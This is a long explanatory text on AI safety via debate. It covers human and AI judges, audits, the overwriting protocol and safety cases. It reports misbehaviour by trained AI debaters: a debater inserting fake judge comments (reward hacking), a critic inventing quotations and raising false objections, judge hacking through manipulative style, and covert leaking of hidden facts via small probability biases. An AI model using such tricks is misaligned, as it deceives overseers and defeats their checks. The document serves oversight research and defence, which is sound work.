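Panel size matters least. If each reading takes three minutes and the correlation between judges' verdicts is 0.2, going from one judge who is right 60% of the time to three such judges adds six minutes per debate and 2.6 points of accuracy. Going from three to seven adds another twelve minutes and 1.9 points. With majority vote, the third judge only has to read the debate if the first two disagree, which happens in 38% of debates here. Skipping the unneeded readings never changes the verdict, and it cuts the average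 reading time for a three-judge panel from nine minutes to just over seven.

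## Sharing verdicts between people and an AI judge

Training needs more verdicts than people can give, even if they answer only one small question per debate. An AI judge therefore has to give most of the verdicts, and the designer has to decide what people contribute.

People can judge some debates in advance to train a model to predict their verdicts. They can judge only the debates where the AI judge is unsure, or check a random sample of its verdicts. They can also write instructions for an off-the-shelf model and judge no debates. A designer can combine these arrangements. The table compares the human time each one takes for 10,000 debates, assuming three minutes per reading and illustrative sample sizes.

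| Arrangement | What people judge | Human time | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge trained on human verdicts | 2,000 debates in advance | 100 hours | Mistakes on debates unlike those 2,000 |
| Assignment by confidence | The 3,000 debates where the AI judge is least sure | 150 hours | Confident mistakes |
| Audit | 500 debates drawn at random | 25 hours | Wrong verdicts outside the sample |
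| Written instructions only | None | Time to write the instructions | Any mistake, since nobody measures them |

### What the AI judge learns from people

A model that learns from human verdicts also learns the raters' habits, such as favouring long arguments. *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a project that has not yet reported results, aims to model how people judge, including their biases. It tests for a bias by switching an advantage from one side of a debate to the other and checking whether the winner changes. Designers could use such a model to find arguments that mislead people. But using it unchanged to reward debaters would teach them to make those arguments, so a judge that rewards debaters should be trained on verdicts from careful raters with enough time.

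Written instructions avoid the need to collect verdicts, but their wording can change the results. In one of the pairings that Elasky and colleagues tested, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 points with the original instructions and by 7.3 with simpler ones. The original instructions urged the AI judge to be sceptical, which made it reject many more correct answers but not many more wrong ones.

Examples in the instructions can also bias a judge. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes an AI judge that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. When most of its examples were acceptances, it departed from human consensus by 29.5 points on one dataset and 19.5 on another. Examples that were mostly rejections had no such effect. Balancing the examples removed this effect but left the judge unreliable on individual answers. The experiment used only one judge model, but giving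 a debate judge equal numbers of example wins for Alice and Bob is an easy precaution.

### Giving people the uncertain cases

In assignment by confidence, the AI judge decides a debate if its confidence is above a threshold, and people decide the rest. Suppose it is confident on 70% of debates and right on 90% of those, but on only 60% of the others. If it decided every debate, it would be right on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 81% of them. If people decide the uncertain debates instead and are right on 75% of those, overall accuracy rises to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 85.5%.

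People need to be better than the AI judge only on the debates they receive, not overall. If they were right on just 55% of the uncertain debates, the combined accuracy would fall to 79.5%. Even in the better case, 14.5% of verdicts are wrong, and almost half of those are confident mistakes by the AI judge that no person sees.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found a gain from this method at Google DeepMind. People judged in this study, but they checked whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate instead of reading full debates. An AI model searched the web and assessed each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common answer, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave this answer. Separately, 475 people checked the same 1,918 sentences without AI help, giving an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence.

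The AI model was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Letting people decide those sentences raised the combined accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose 0.62 because it was among the thresholds that worked best on these sentences, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

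In a later round, raters saw the model's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. Their majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Other raters saw two AI-written cases, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate, as in a debate with a single simultaneous turn. They did no better than raters without help, and significantly worse than those who saw only the evidence. Jain and colleagues suggest that these raters may have ignored the cases.

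The best form of help also changed as raters gained experience. Their individual accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7% between the first and last rounds, and by then showing them the evidence no longer helped. Showing them the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. Designers who give raters AI assistance should therefore test it again once the raters have experience.

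A larger study found almost no gain from assigning items to either people or an AI. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe actions by AI agents and deceptive behaviour. Again, the items were not debates. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of items and the AI model Sonnet on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so accuracy would have reached 78.0% if every item had gone to whichever judge was right.

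The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and source of answers. Even when they picked the assignment rule that did best on the test items for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. The models' confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Rescaling the confidence to improve its calibration does not necessarily help, because it can leave the answers ranked in the same order by confidence.

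Jain and colleagues used a model trained for a single task, with 50 attempts per sentence, which may explain why their method worked better. Anyone planning to assign debates by confidence should set the threshold on one set of test debates and measure the gain on another.

An AI judge's confidence can also depend on who wrote the answer. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) notes that judges can be overconfident about answers from their own model family. If people review only the cases where the judge is unsure, they would be less likely to see those answers. The paper proposes adjusting confidence so that it is accurate within particular groups of answers as well as on average. A designer can at least compare the judge's confidence with its accuracy separately for each debater.

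### Correcting the average with an audit

An audit needs fewer human verdicts because it only corrects an average. Suppose an AI judge decides 10,000 debates and finds for Alice in 80% of them. People and the AI judge then both decide another 500 debates drawn at random from the same source. In 50 of these, the AI judge finds for Alice and people find for Bob, and in 20 the reverse happens. The AI judge therefore finds for Alice 6 percentage points too often, since (50 − 20)/500 = 6%. The corrected estimate is that people would have found for Alice in 74% of the 10,000 debates.

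This is a simple case of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. The general formula for an average is

corrected average = average AI verdict on the N unaudited debates − average of (AI verdict − human verdict) on the n audited debates

with 1 for a verdict for Alice and 0 for a verdict for Bob. The correction is right on average however poor the AI judge is, provided that the audited debates are a random sample. The 95% confidence interval is

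± 1.96 × √(variance of (AI − human)/n + variance of AI/N)

In the example, the AI verdict minus the human verdict is +1 in 10% of audited debates, −1 in 4%, and 0 in the rest. The variance of this difference is 0.14 − 0.06², or about 0.136, and the variance of the AI verdicts is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With n = 500 and N = 10,000, the interval is ±3.3 points, from 70.7% to 77.3%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the audit, so a million more AI verdicts would hardly narrow the interval.

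The 500 human verdicts alone would have given ±3.8 points. The 10,000 AI verdicts are thus worth about 170 extra human ones. If the AI judge disagreed with people more often, the corrected estimate could even be less precise than the human verdicts alone, a problem that *PPI++* (2023) solves with an adjustable weight λ:

human average on the audited debates + λ × (AI average on the unaudited debates − AI average on the audited debates)

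Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 uses only the human verdicts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that with a suitable λ, the variance is never higher than with human verdicts alone. The table shows the effect for two audits that both find a bias of 6 points.

| Disagreements in 500 audited debates | Human verdicts alone | Plain correction | Best λ |
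|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (50 in Alice's favour, 20 in Bob's) | ±3.8 points | ±3.3 points | ±3.1 points, λ = 0.64 |
| 126 (78 in Alice's favour, 48 in Bob's) | ±3.8 points | ±4.4 points | ±3.7 points, λ = 0.31 |

An older method calculates the correction from the AI judge's two error rates. In the first audit, the AI judge agreed with people on 350 of the 370 debates they decided for Alice (94.6%), but on only 80 of the 130 they decided for Bob (61.5%). The older method also gives 74%, but with an interval of ±5.1 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method is always less precise than prediction-powered inference in large samples.

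The two rates are still worth calculating in any audit. Here the AI judge sides with Alice in 38% of the debates that people give to Bob, even though the average error is only 6 points. In training, those verdicts would reward her for flawed answers.

An audit cannot repair those rewards, because it doesn't show which of the unaudited verdicts are wrong. It is more useful for comparing two protocols or checking on a training run. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction may not hold equally well for different models, so it may stop being valid when the debaters change. Because training produces a new model at every update, the designer has to repeat the audit.

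When people judge only the debates the AI judge is uncertain about, their verdicts can't serve as an audit of the AI judge, because those debates aren't a random sample of all debates. People also need to check some of its confident verdicts. In the earlier assignment example, checking a random 200 of the confident verdicts would estimate their 10% error rate to within about four percentage points.

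### How closely AI judges match people

The choice of AI judge can greatly affect the result. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous AI answers. None of the comparisons was a debate. Agreement between the models and the human voters was low, with a median of 0.22 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

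The researchers also used each judge's verdicts to rank the nine AI systems that had written the answers. The correlation with the ranking from human votes ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. Two inexpensive models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, matched the voters better than the larger Claude Opus 5.5 did. The most capable model may therefore not be the best stand-in for people, although matching the voters better doesn't mean the two models' verdicts were more accurate.

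Collecting more verdicts from an AI judge doesn't fix a poor match with human voters. Human votes showed a clear preference in 23 pairs of systems, but Opus failed to reproduce that preference reliably in eight of them, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Adding other models has limited benefit because AI judges on a panel share mistakes. Three inexpensive judges all disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent.

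Some of these disagreements may come from the voters, since only one person voted on each comparison. A designer can avoid this ambiguity by asking two people to judge some of the audited debates. If the two people agree with each other on 80% of those debates, an AI judge that agrees with each of them on about 80% may be as good a stand-in as another person.

An AI judge's ability also limits how much human work it can save. Han and Kim cite a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates, correcting its bias can save at most half of the trusted labels. AI judges in debate are usually weaker than the debaters, so this limit is likely to apply. In the first row of the audit table, the best correction makes 500 human verdicts as informative as about 780, a saving of 36%.

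### When a critic helps a weak AI judge

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used only AI judges in their 2024 experiments and found little or no benefit from debate when the judge could see the same material as the debaters. Elasky and colleagues studied the same situation in 2026, again without human judges, using programming problems and logic puzzles whose answers software could check. In their proposer-critic debates, both debaters were copies of one model, and a weaker model decided whether the proposed answer was correct.

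In three of the five pairings of debater and judge tested, debate improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 points compared with consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers, which matters because accepting a wrong answer during training rewards it. Debate had no clear effect in the other two pairings.

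Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, give the example of a program meant to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a requested sum. The program rejected a sum only if it was smaller than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. The judge accepted the program at first. When the critic suggested trying three nodes and a sum of three, the judge worked out that the minimum sum was five and rejected the program.

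In another debate, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n was 0. A weaker judge dismissed the objection by claiming that the program handled this case separately, which it did not. In that pairing, the judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but in only 31% after debate. A designer should therefore read some of the AI judge's explanations as well as count its correct verdicts.

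The critic's first objection provided almost all the benefit. In the successful pairings, removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. Leaving them out could make labelling cheaper, but Elasky and colleagues did not train the debaters, and trained debaters might use rebuttals better.

### Training debaters against an AI judge

Kenton and colleagues did train debaters in their 2026 experiments, again without human judges. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its solutions and did not change during training. In the comparison condition, the judge received only the solution from one debater, Alice. In the debate condition, it also received a short critique from Bob, played by the same model. A third condition rewarded Alice directly for correct answers. In the other two, the researchers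 used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising after her accuracy had started to fall, a pattern known as reward hacking. She learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or Bob. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

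With Bob in the debate, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Her peak was 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when she was rewarded for correct answers. The modest two-point gain from adding Bob matters less than avoiding the later decline, because on questions without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training.

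Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, he soon won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain subtle errors. Even when told to confirm correct solutions, he learned to object to them because objections brought him more reward. With a weaker judge that could not reason before answering, he invented quotations, which the judge often accepted as real. When Alice could reply, her accuracy returned almost to its level with the stronger judge.

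Kenton and colleagues report a less favourable result from a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in 2026. Accuracy improved there too, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with false objections. The two studies used different models and problems, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Both used mathematics problems, which have definite answers, so neither shows whether a critic would protect the judge on a question like the one about the wage report, where much depends on judgement.

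### Learning from verdicts alone

Debaters can also go wrong without exploiting the judge, because they see only verdicts and never the correct answers. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* proves this with a small example that involves no people or experiments. Alice repeatedly faces the same yes-or-no question, and each time she chooses an answer and one of two arguments. The judge returns the true answer whatever Bob says if she uses the sound argument, but returns whatever answer Bob supports if she uses the weak one. Alice keeps a combination that wins and replaces one that loses.

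Alice has a one-in-four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If Bob concedes, the judge accepts her answer, and she never has a reason to change it. Over 10,000 debates, this produces at least 2,500 wrong answers on average, even though Alice loses no more than 1.5 debates on average. If Bob always objects instead, she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before settling on the truth.

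The paper therefore recommends judging Bob by the debates he lost but could have won. An experiment's designer can give him answers with known flaws and count how often he objects. Kenton and colleagues saw Bob concede often early in training, so a high win rate for Alice at that stage may be weak evidence of the quality of her answers.

Even this measure of Bob's performance doesn't always lead to the truth. In another of the paper's examples, debaters who compete in this way can be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. But the cooperating debaters in the theory already want to find the truth, and training is supposed to produce that motivation.

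Wrong verdicts can make learning much harder. Suppose the best learner would make d mistakes in the worst case with a perfect judge, but the actual judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary learning with visible labels, k wrong labels lead to about k mistakes plus a smaller term. For some debate problems, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to k × d, even when the debaters cooperate. With d = 10 and k = 100, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes, compared with a little over 100 in ordinary learning. The paper also describes a method that averages at most 16 × k × d mistakes.

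These are worst cases, in which the wrong verdicts come where they do the most damage. But debaters can learn to provoke the judge's mistakes, so a low overall error rate isn't enough to show that an AI judge is safe to train against.

### Detecting a failing AI judge

The main sign of failure is that one debater's win rate rises while the AI judge agrees less often with human verdicts on audited debates. In a constant-sum debate, both sides can't win more often at once, so the designer should track Alice and Bob separately. Suppose Alice wins 60% of debates at the start of training, and the AI judge agrees with people on 170 of 200 audited debates (85%). Later, Alice wins 80%, but the judge agrees with people on only 140 of 200 (70%). A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. If her win rate had risen while agreement stayed at 85%, she might simply have become a better debater.

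The rate at which an AI judge agrees with people can be misleading when most answers are correct. If people side with Alice in 90% of debates, a judge that always sides with her agrees with them 90% of the time, but its verdicts provide no information. Kenton and colleagues instead measured the correlation between verdicts and correct answers, which gives such a judge no credit. A designer can likewise measure the correlation between the AI judge's verdicts and human verdicts.

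Auditors shouldn't see the AI judge's verdict before they give their own. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, groups without AI help were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. This fell to 20.6% when groups saw candidate answers from Sonnet. Auditors with that kind of help would miss many of the errors they are meant to find.

If agreement falls, the designer can stop training, return to the last version of the debaters that passed the audit, and replace or retrain the AI judge. Auditing 200 debates takes about ten hours of reading, so ten audits during a training run would take 100 hours. Finding rare errors requires a larger sample, since a trick that appears in 1% of debates would appear only about twice in each audit.

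## Protecting the verdict from systematic human error

An audit compares an AI judge with people, so it can't detect a mistake that people make too. Suppose Alice checks whether wages in the two groups of districts moved together in the years before the training scheme. She finds no statistically significant difference and tells the judge that the wages therefore moved in parallel. This doesn't follow, because a small sample can hide a large difference, but the argument sounds right to many people without statistical training. If raters accept it and the AI judge has learned from them, both will give the same wrong verdict.

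A systematic error is a mistake that people make repeatedly on the same kind of question. A majority vote removes most random errors, such as a rater occasionally misreading the years in a table, but not systematic ones. If 70% of raters wrongly accept Alice's argument about significance, a majority of seven is right only 12.6% of the time, and a larger panel does even worse.

### How debaters learn to exploit people's mistakes

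When a debater wins by exploiting a weakness in the judge, researchers call it judge hacking. This can happen even if the debater can't identify its own argument as misleading, because training reinforces whatever wins.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, expect the same selection in AI agents that do research, with the agents' mistakes concentrating among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose reviewers read 100 flawed arguments, 50 with a kind of flaw they catch 90% of the time and 50 with a kind they catch 10% of the time. If training removes the 50 they catch, 5 arguments of the first kind and 45 of the second remain. On a second reading, the reviewers would catch only 9 of these, so the share of flaws they catch would fall from 50% to 18% even though their skill hasn't changed.

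*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* measured how far style alone can move human judges. The study used generated debates about four detective stories with known culprits. In the manipulated versions, one debater placed information where it would influence how judges read the rest of the argument, used logical fallacies, wrote in jargon or wrote more. Each of 369 people read one debate. Manipulation raised that debater's share of the verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), averaged over debates where the debater accused the culprit and debates where the debater accused an innocent suspect. All four styles had an effect in the same direction, but none was significant by itself. Only 30% of the people who read a manipulated debate could say which side was manipulated. Those people sided with the manipulated side 48% of the time, while those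 who couldn't identify it did so 63% of the time.

In an otherwise balanced debate, an 8.6-point shift means one judge sides with the manipulative debater 58.6% of the time. A majority of seven independent judges would do so 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 would do so 96% of the time.

The researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI models, so a typical piece of jargon probably has a smaller effect than the ones they tested. But they told the debaters which styles to use, and a debater trained on thousands of human verdicts might find stronger ones. They also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. However, the order never changed within a story and each figure comes from only two stories, so one pair may have been easier.

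An opposing debater can limit this kind of exploitation. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, when the AI judge did not learn, accuracy under consultancy fell as the consultant became more capable, while accuracy under debate stayed flat. But debate barely outperformed combining the judge's verdicts on random parts of the image, so the opponent seems to have mainly kept the other debater from exploiting the judge's quirks.

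A varied jury is another possible defence. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata, in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), showed that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk. For this to work, the judges need different weaknesses. Suppose an argument fools 90% of economists but only 10% of engineers and 10% of lawyers. It would win a majority on a jury of three economists 97% of the time, but on a jury of one economist, one engineer and one lawyer only 17% of the time.

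A debater trained against the mixed jury would look for something else, such as an argument that fools 60% of each profession, which would win 65% of the time. Voudouris and colleagues therefore consider it crucial that a jury holds up against the worst claim a debater could choose. Carro and colleagues' own jury experiments used assigned statements, so they measured only average performance.

### Letting the challenger overwrite human answers

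Another approach is to accept that people make systematic errors and look for conclusions that would survive them. Irving described a protocol for this in UK AISI's 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob, the challenger, tries to refute her:

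1. The designer chooses ε and a collection of questions against which to measure it.
2. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions for overwriting. It may mark at most a fraction ε of the collection.
3. The debate proceeds as usual until it needs a human answer.
4. If Bob's rule doesn't mark the question, the person's answer counts. If it does, Bob can replace the answer with any other.
5. Alice wins only if her claim holds with Bob's answers in place.

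If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would hold despite errors on any set of questions making up a fraction ε of the total. Bob could choose the set of questions that people actually get wrong, so her claim holds despite those errors too.

In the earlier example of the 99 papers, suppose the collection contains only the questions about them, and people say that 66 of the papers are sound and support the assumption. If ε is 10%, Bob can change 9 of these answers from yes to no, and the remaining 57 are still a majority. If ε is 20%, he can change 19, which leaves 47, and Alice loses even if her claim is true. A claim that needs all 99 answers to be yes fails as soon as Bob can overwrite one.

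Papers can also share a flaw that people overlook. If raters wrongly trust a statistical method that 40 of the 99 papers use, they may be wrong on 40% of the questions. Alice's claim survives only while ε is below about 17%, so she can't win with an ε large enough to cover that error. Bowkis and colleagues consider correlated evidence like this a general problem for debate, which has no good way to combine it.

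Bob has to commit to his rule in advance. Otherwise he could wait for a human answer that hurts him and then claim it was one of the few he meant to overwrite. But the rule has to cover every possible question, so it is far too large to write out. UK AISI solves this by saving a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, after he has seen the main question. Cliff decides whether to mark a question, then returns to its saved state before the next one. It can't adapt to how the debate is going, and both Alice and Bob know how it will respond.

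Software can test Cliff on a sample from the collection without human time. If ε is 1%, Cliff should mark at most about 100 of 10,000 sampled questions, and 150 would clearly be too many.

However, Cliff has to work out which answers to overwrite before the debate has shown which ones matter. UK AISI suggests building the rule gradually during the debate, but doesn't know how to do this when different branches of the argument involve overlapping questions. It is also unclear what the protocol guarantees when the debaters have limited ability. The guarantee might then cover only errors that follow a pattern simple enough for a debater to describe.

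### Ordinary questions and the questions that debates produce

The main difficulty comes from the choice of collection in the first step. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 questions people ordinarily receive are about whether a non-significant difference proves that two groups are equal. If people get all 50 wrong and everything else right, their error rate is 0.5%, which is within an ε of 1%. But if the debaters learn to steer every debate to a question of this kind, every human answer they receive is wrong, even though the assumption about ε still holds.

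If the designer measures ε on ordinary questions, Bob can overwrite all 50 answers. Alice's false claims then fail, but so do any true claims that depend on those questions. Bob could also overwrite the answers about all 99 papers, because they make up less than 1% of 10,000 questions. If the designer measures ε on the questions that debates produce, Bob can overwrite only one answer in a hundred, even though people answer all of those questions wrongly.

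A commenter on the post illustrated the first problem by replacing people with an oracle that can tell whether a computer program will ever stop. In a debate about one program, the relevant answers are a tiny fraction of all the answers the oracle could give. Bob can therefore overwrite all the relevant answers, and Alice can win only if she can prove her claim without the oracle.

The designer can collect the questions that come up in debates from the trained debaters' transcripts, but she may not have a good sample of ordinary questions. With both samples, she can calculate an upper limit on the error rate in debates. If no question is more than five times as common in debates as in ordinary use, a 1% error rate on ordinary questions means that at most 5% of the answers in debates are wrong. In the example, the questions about significance are 200 times as common in debates, so this calculation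 gives no useful limit.

In a discussion of UK AISI's safety case sketch, Irving suggested looking for protocols that report uncertainty when the two sets of questions differ too much. He compared this to Newtonian physics, whose limits started to appear long before anyone had a better theory. Debaters might similarly show that a question lies outside the range where people's judgement is reliable, even if they can't get people to accept the right answer. The commenter he was answering doubted that anyone could identify such a range for philosophical questions. Irving acknowledged that if too many useful questions fall outside the range, the protocol won't be competitive.

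### Choosing ε without an answer key

The commenter with the program example also asked how an experiment could verify ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that people can sometimes answer more accurately with more resources, such as a team of experts with more time. If the designer also knows which questions are ordinary, comparing the original answers with the experts' answers provides some evidence about ε. For example, if experts overturn 12 of 1,000 ordinary answers, they would probably overturn between 0.6% and 2.1% of ordinary answers overall. But the comparison doesn't count mistakes that the experts share with everyone else.

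His second suggestion was to raise ε until the debates stop making progress on the task, then lower it a little. He admitted that this isn't a great option. A value chosen this way depends on how much overwriting the task can tolerate, so it could be 0.3% when people are wrong on 3% of questions, and the designer would have no way of noticing.

### What a safety case requires of human judgement

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UK AISI's 2025 safety case sketch covers an AI agent that does AI research in an isolated data centre, where one mistake can do only limited harm. It excludes questions that involve value judgements because the researchers want a field where people have less systematic bias. A model that imitates human judges decides the training debates, so the argument requires that people make few systematic errors and that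 the model adds few of its own when imitating them. For example, if people are wrong on 3% of the questions and the model departs from their judgement on another 4%, up to 7% of the model's answers could be wrong. The researchers expect random errors to cancel out during training.

| What has to be true | Evidence the sketch proposes | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| People make few systematic errors where answers can be checked | Trial debates in fields such as mathematics | The results may not apply to other fields |
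| People make few systematic errors elsewhere | A check that their judgements look reasonable and avoid known biases | People may have biases that nobody has identified |
| The remaining errors are few enough | None specified | Nobody knows how few is enough |
| The model imitates people faithfully | Tests showing that it isn't capable of deliberate deception | A capable model may not pass such tests |
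| True answers to small questions lead to a true conclusion | Theoretical arguments | A word can change its meaning between questions |

The last gap can occur even when every rater answers correctly. In the wage debate, Alice could use "comparable" to cover any training scheme when she adds up the papers, but only rural schemes when she argues that the papers are relevant. A rater who sees only one of these claims can't notice the change. Cross-examination guards against such inconsistencies, but the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which does not.

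UK AISI expects getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. It suggests giving people better tools, finding the right number and type of judges, and letting debaters block claims that people tend to misjudge. Kenton and colleagues gave their AI judge a fixed rule of this kind. The judge had to reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it, because Alice might cite results that don't exist. The rule also rejects some correct solutions.

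Another commenter doubted that two superhuman debaters would learn to convey difficult truths, and thought they might compete to manipulate the judge instead. One of the researchers replied that honesty is more likely to win in recursive debate, which repeatedly breaks claims down. In the researcher's view, a debater can lose over a single inconsistency or manipulative move and can't hide it among many claims. The detective-story experiment doesn't test this reply, since its judges read whole debates.

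### Winning honestly with selected truths

A debater can also mislead a judge who reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, where the correct answer is yes. One debater could prove this with evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance. Everything it says may be true, and it deserves to win. But the judge also forms an opinion about who is to blame, which the opposing debater had no reason to dispute.

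To measure how much a debater can convey in this way, Holland and colleagues use the version of cross-examination in which Alice states the probability of a yes at each step. To reveal a hidden fact, such as whether maintenance was neglected, she adds a small amount Δ to every probability if maintenance was neglected and subtracts Δ if it wasn't. If Δ is below 1/(16d), with d equal to 150K as before, her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the plan returns yes. Over T steps, the information in the transcript about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the fact is fully revealed. A larger Δ reveals the fact sooner, but it also makes Bob more likely to notice and Alice more likely to lose.

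For K = 1, the safe limit for Alice is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Suppose the honest probability is 50% at every step, and an observer who knows this counts the yes answers. With Δ at the limit, the observer could guess the hidden fact correctly 53% of the time after 10,000 steps, 80% after a million and 98% after six million. Few real debates would be that long, but a debater that writes in ordinary language and chooses its own evidence probably has much more freedom than the theorem allows for.

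Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge a persistent bias as well as a single wrong probability. The verifier averages the difference between Alice's probability and the share of people who said yes over the last W steps. Random differences tend to cancel out, leaving any constant bias. Bob's challenge succeeds if the average differs from zero by at least 1/(4d√W). If Alice's bias is at least 1/(d√W), she wins at most 1 in 150 debates, while an unbiased Alice with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time.

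A window of 256 steps can catch a bias of 1/2,400 when K is 1, and catching half that bias takes 1,024 steps. But the verifier needs human answers for every step in the window. If each step needs as many answers as the original protocol requires for one disputed step, 256 steps need about five billion. The check also fails if Alice alternates between raising and lowering her probabilities, because the differences average out to zero. Holland and colleagues claim only that the check limits the strategy they studied.

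A designer can ask judges related questions before and after the debate. If 30% blame poor maintenance before the bridge debate and 60% do afterwards, she should hold a separate debate about maintenance before anyone acts on that belief.

### Checks for someone running a debate

1. Before the first debate, decide what error rate is acceptable and collect a sample of the questions people ordinarily answer. Fix the result that will stop the use of the verdicts, so that nobody can adjust it later.
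2. For every verdict, log the exact question, everything the judge saw, the speaking order, her belief beforehand, her confidence and the time she took. Have her restate the question and name the argument that decided it. In Michael and colleagues' debates with wrong verdicts, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of cases and misread the question in 17%.
3. Sort the questions that reach people by kind, and compare their shares with the ordinary sample. If a kind of question grows from 0.5% to 10%, check it separately.
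4. Have experts re-judge a random sample of debates, plus extra ones of every kind that has grown quickly. Give them the full sources and more time, and hide the original verdict. Include confident and unanimous verdicts.
5. Have a second ordinary judge read the same debates. If ordinary judges agree with each other but the experts overrule them, the error is probably systematic.
6. Test for manipulation by adding jargon or padding to one side of a finished debate, and to the other side in a second version. With about 130 new judges for each version, there is an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the detective stories.
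7. Stop using the verdicts if the experts overturn too many. If 5% is acceptable, one possible rule is to stop at 16 of 200. This would cause a false alarm about 4% of the time at a true rate of 5%, and catch a true rate of 10% about 85% of the time. Apply a similar rule to each common kind of question.
8. Stop using the verdicts on any kind of question where independent experts can't agree on the answer, since nobody can then tell how often the judges are wrong. In training, also discard the rewards from those debates and roll the debaters back, as after a failed audit.
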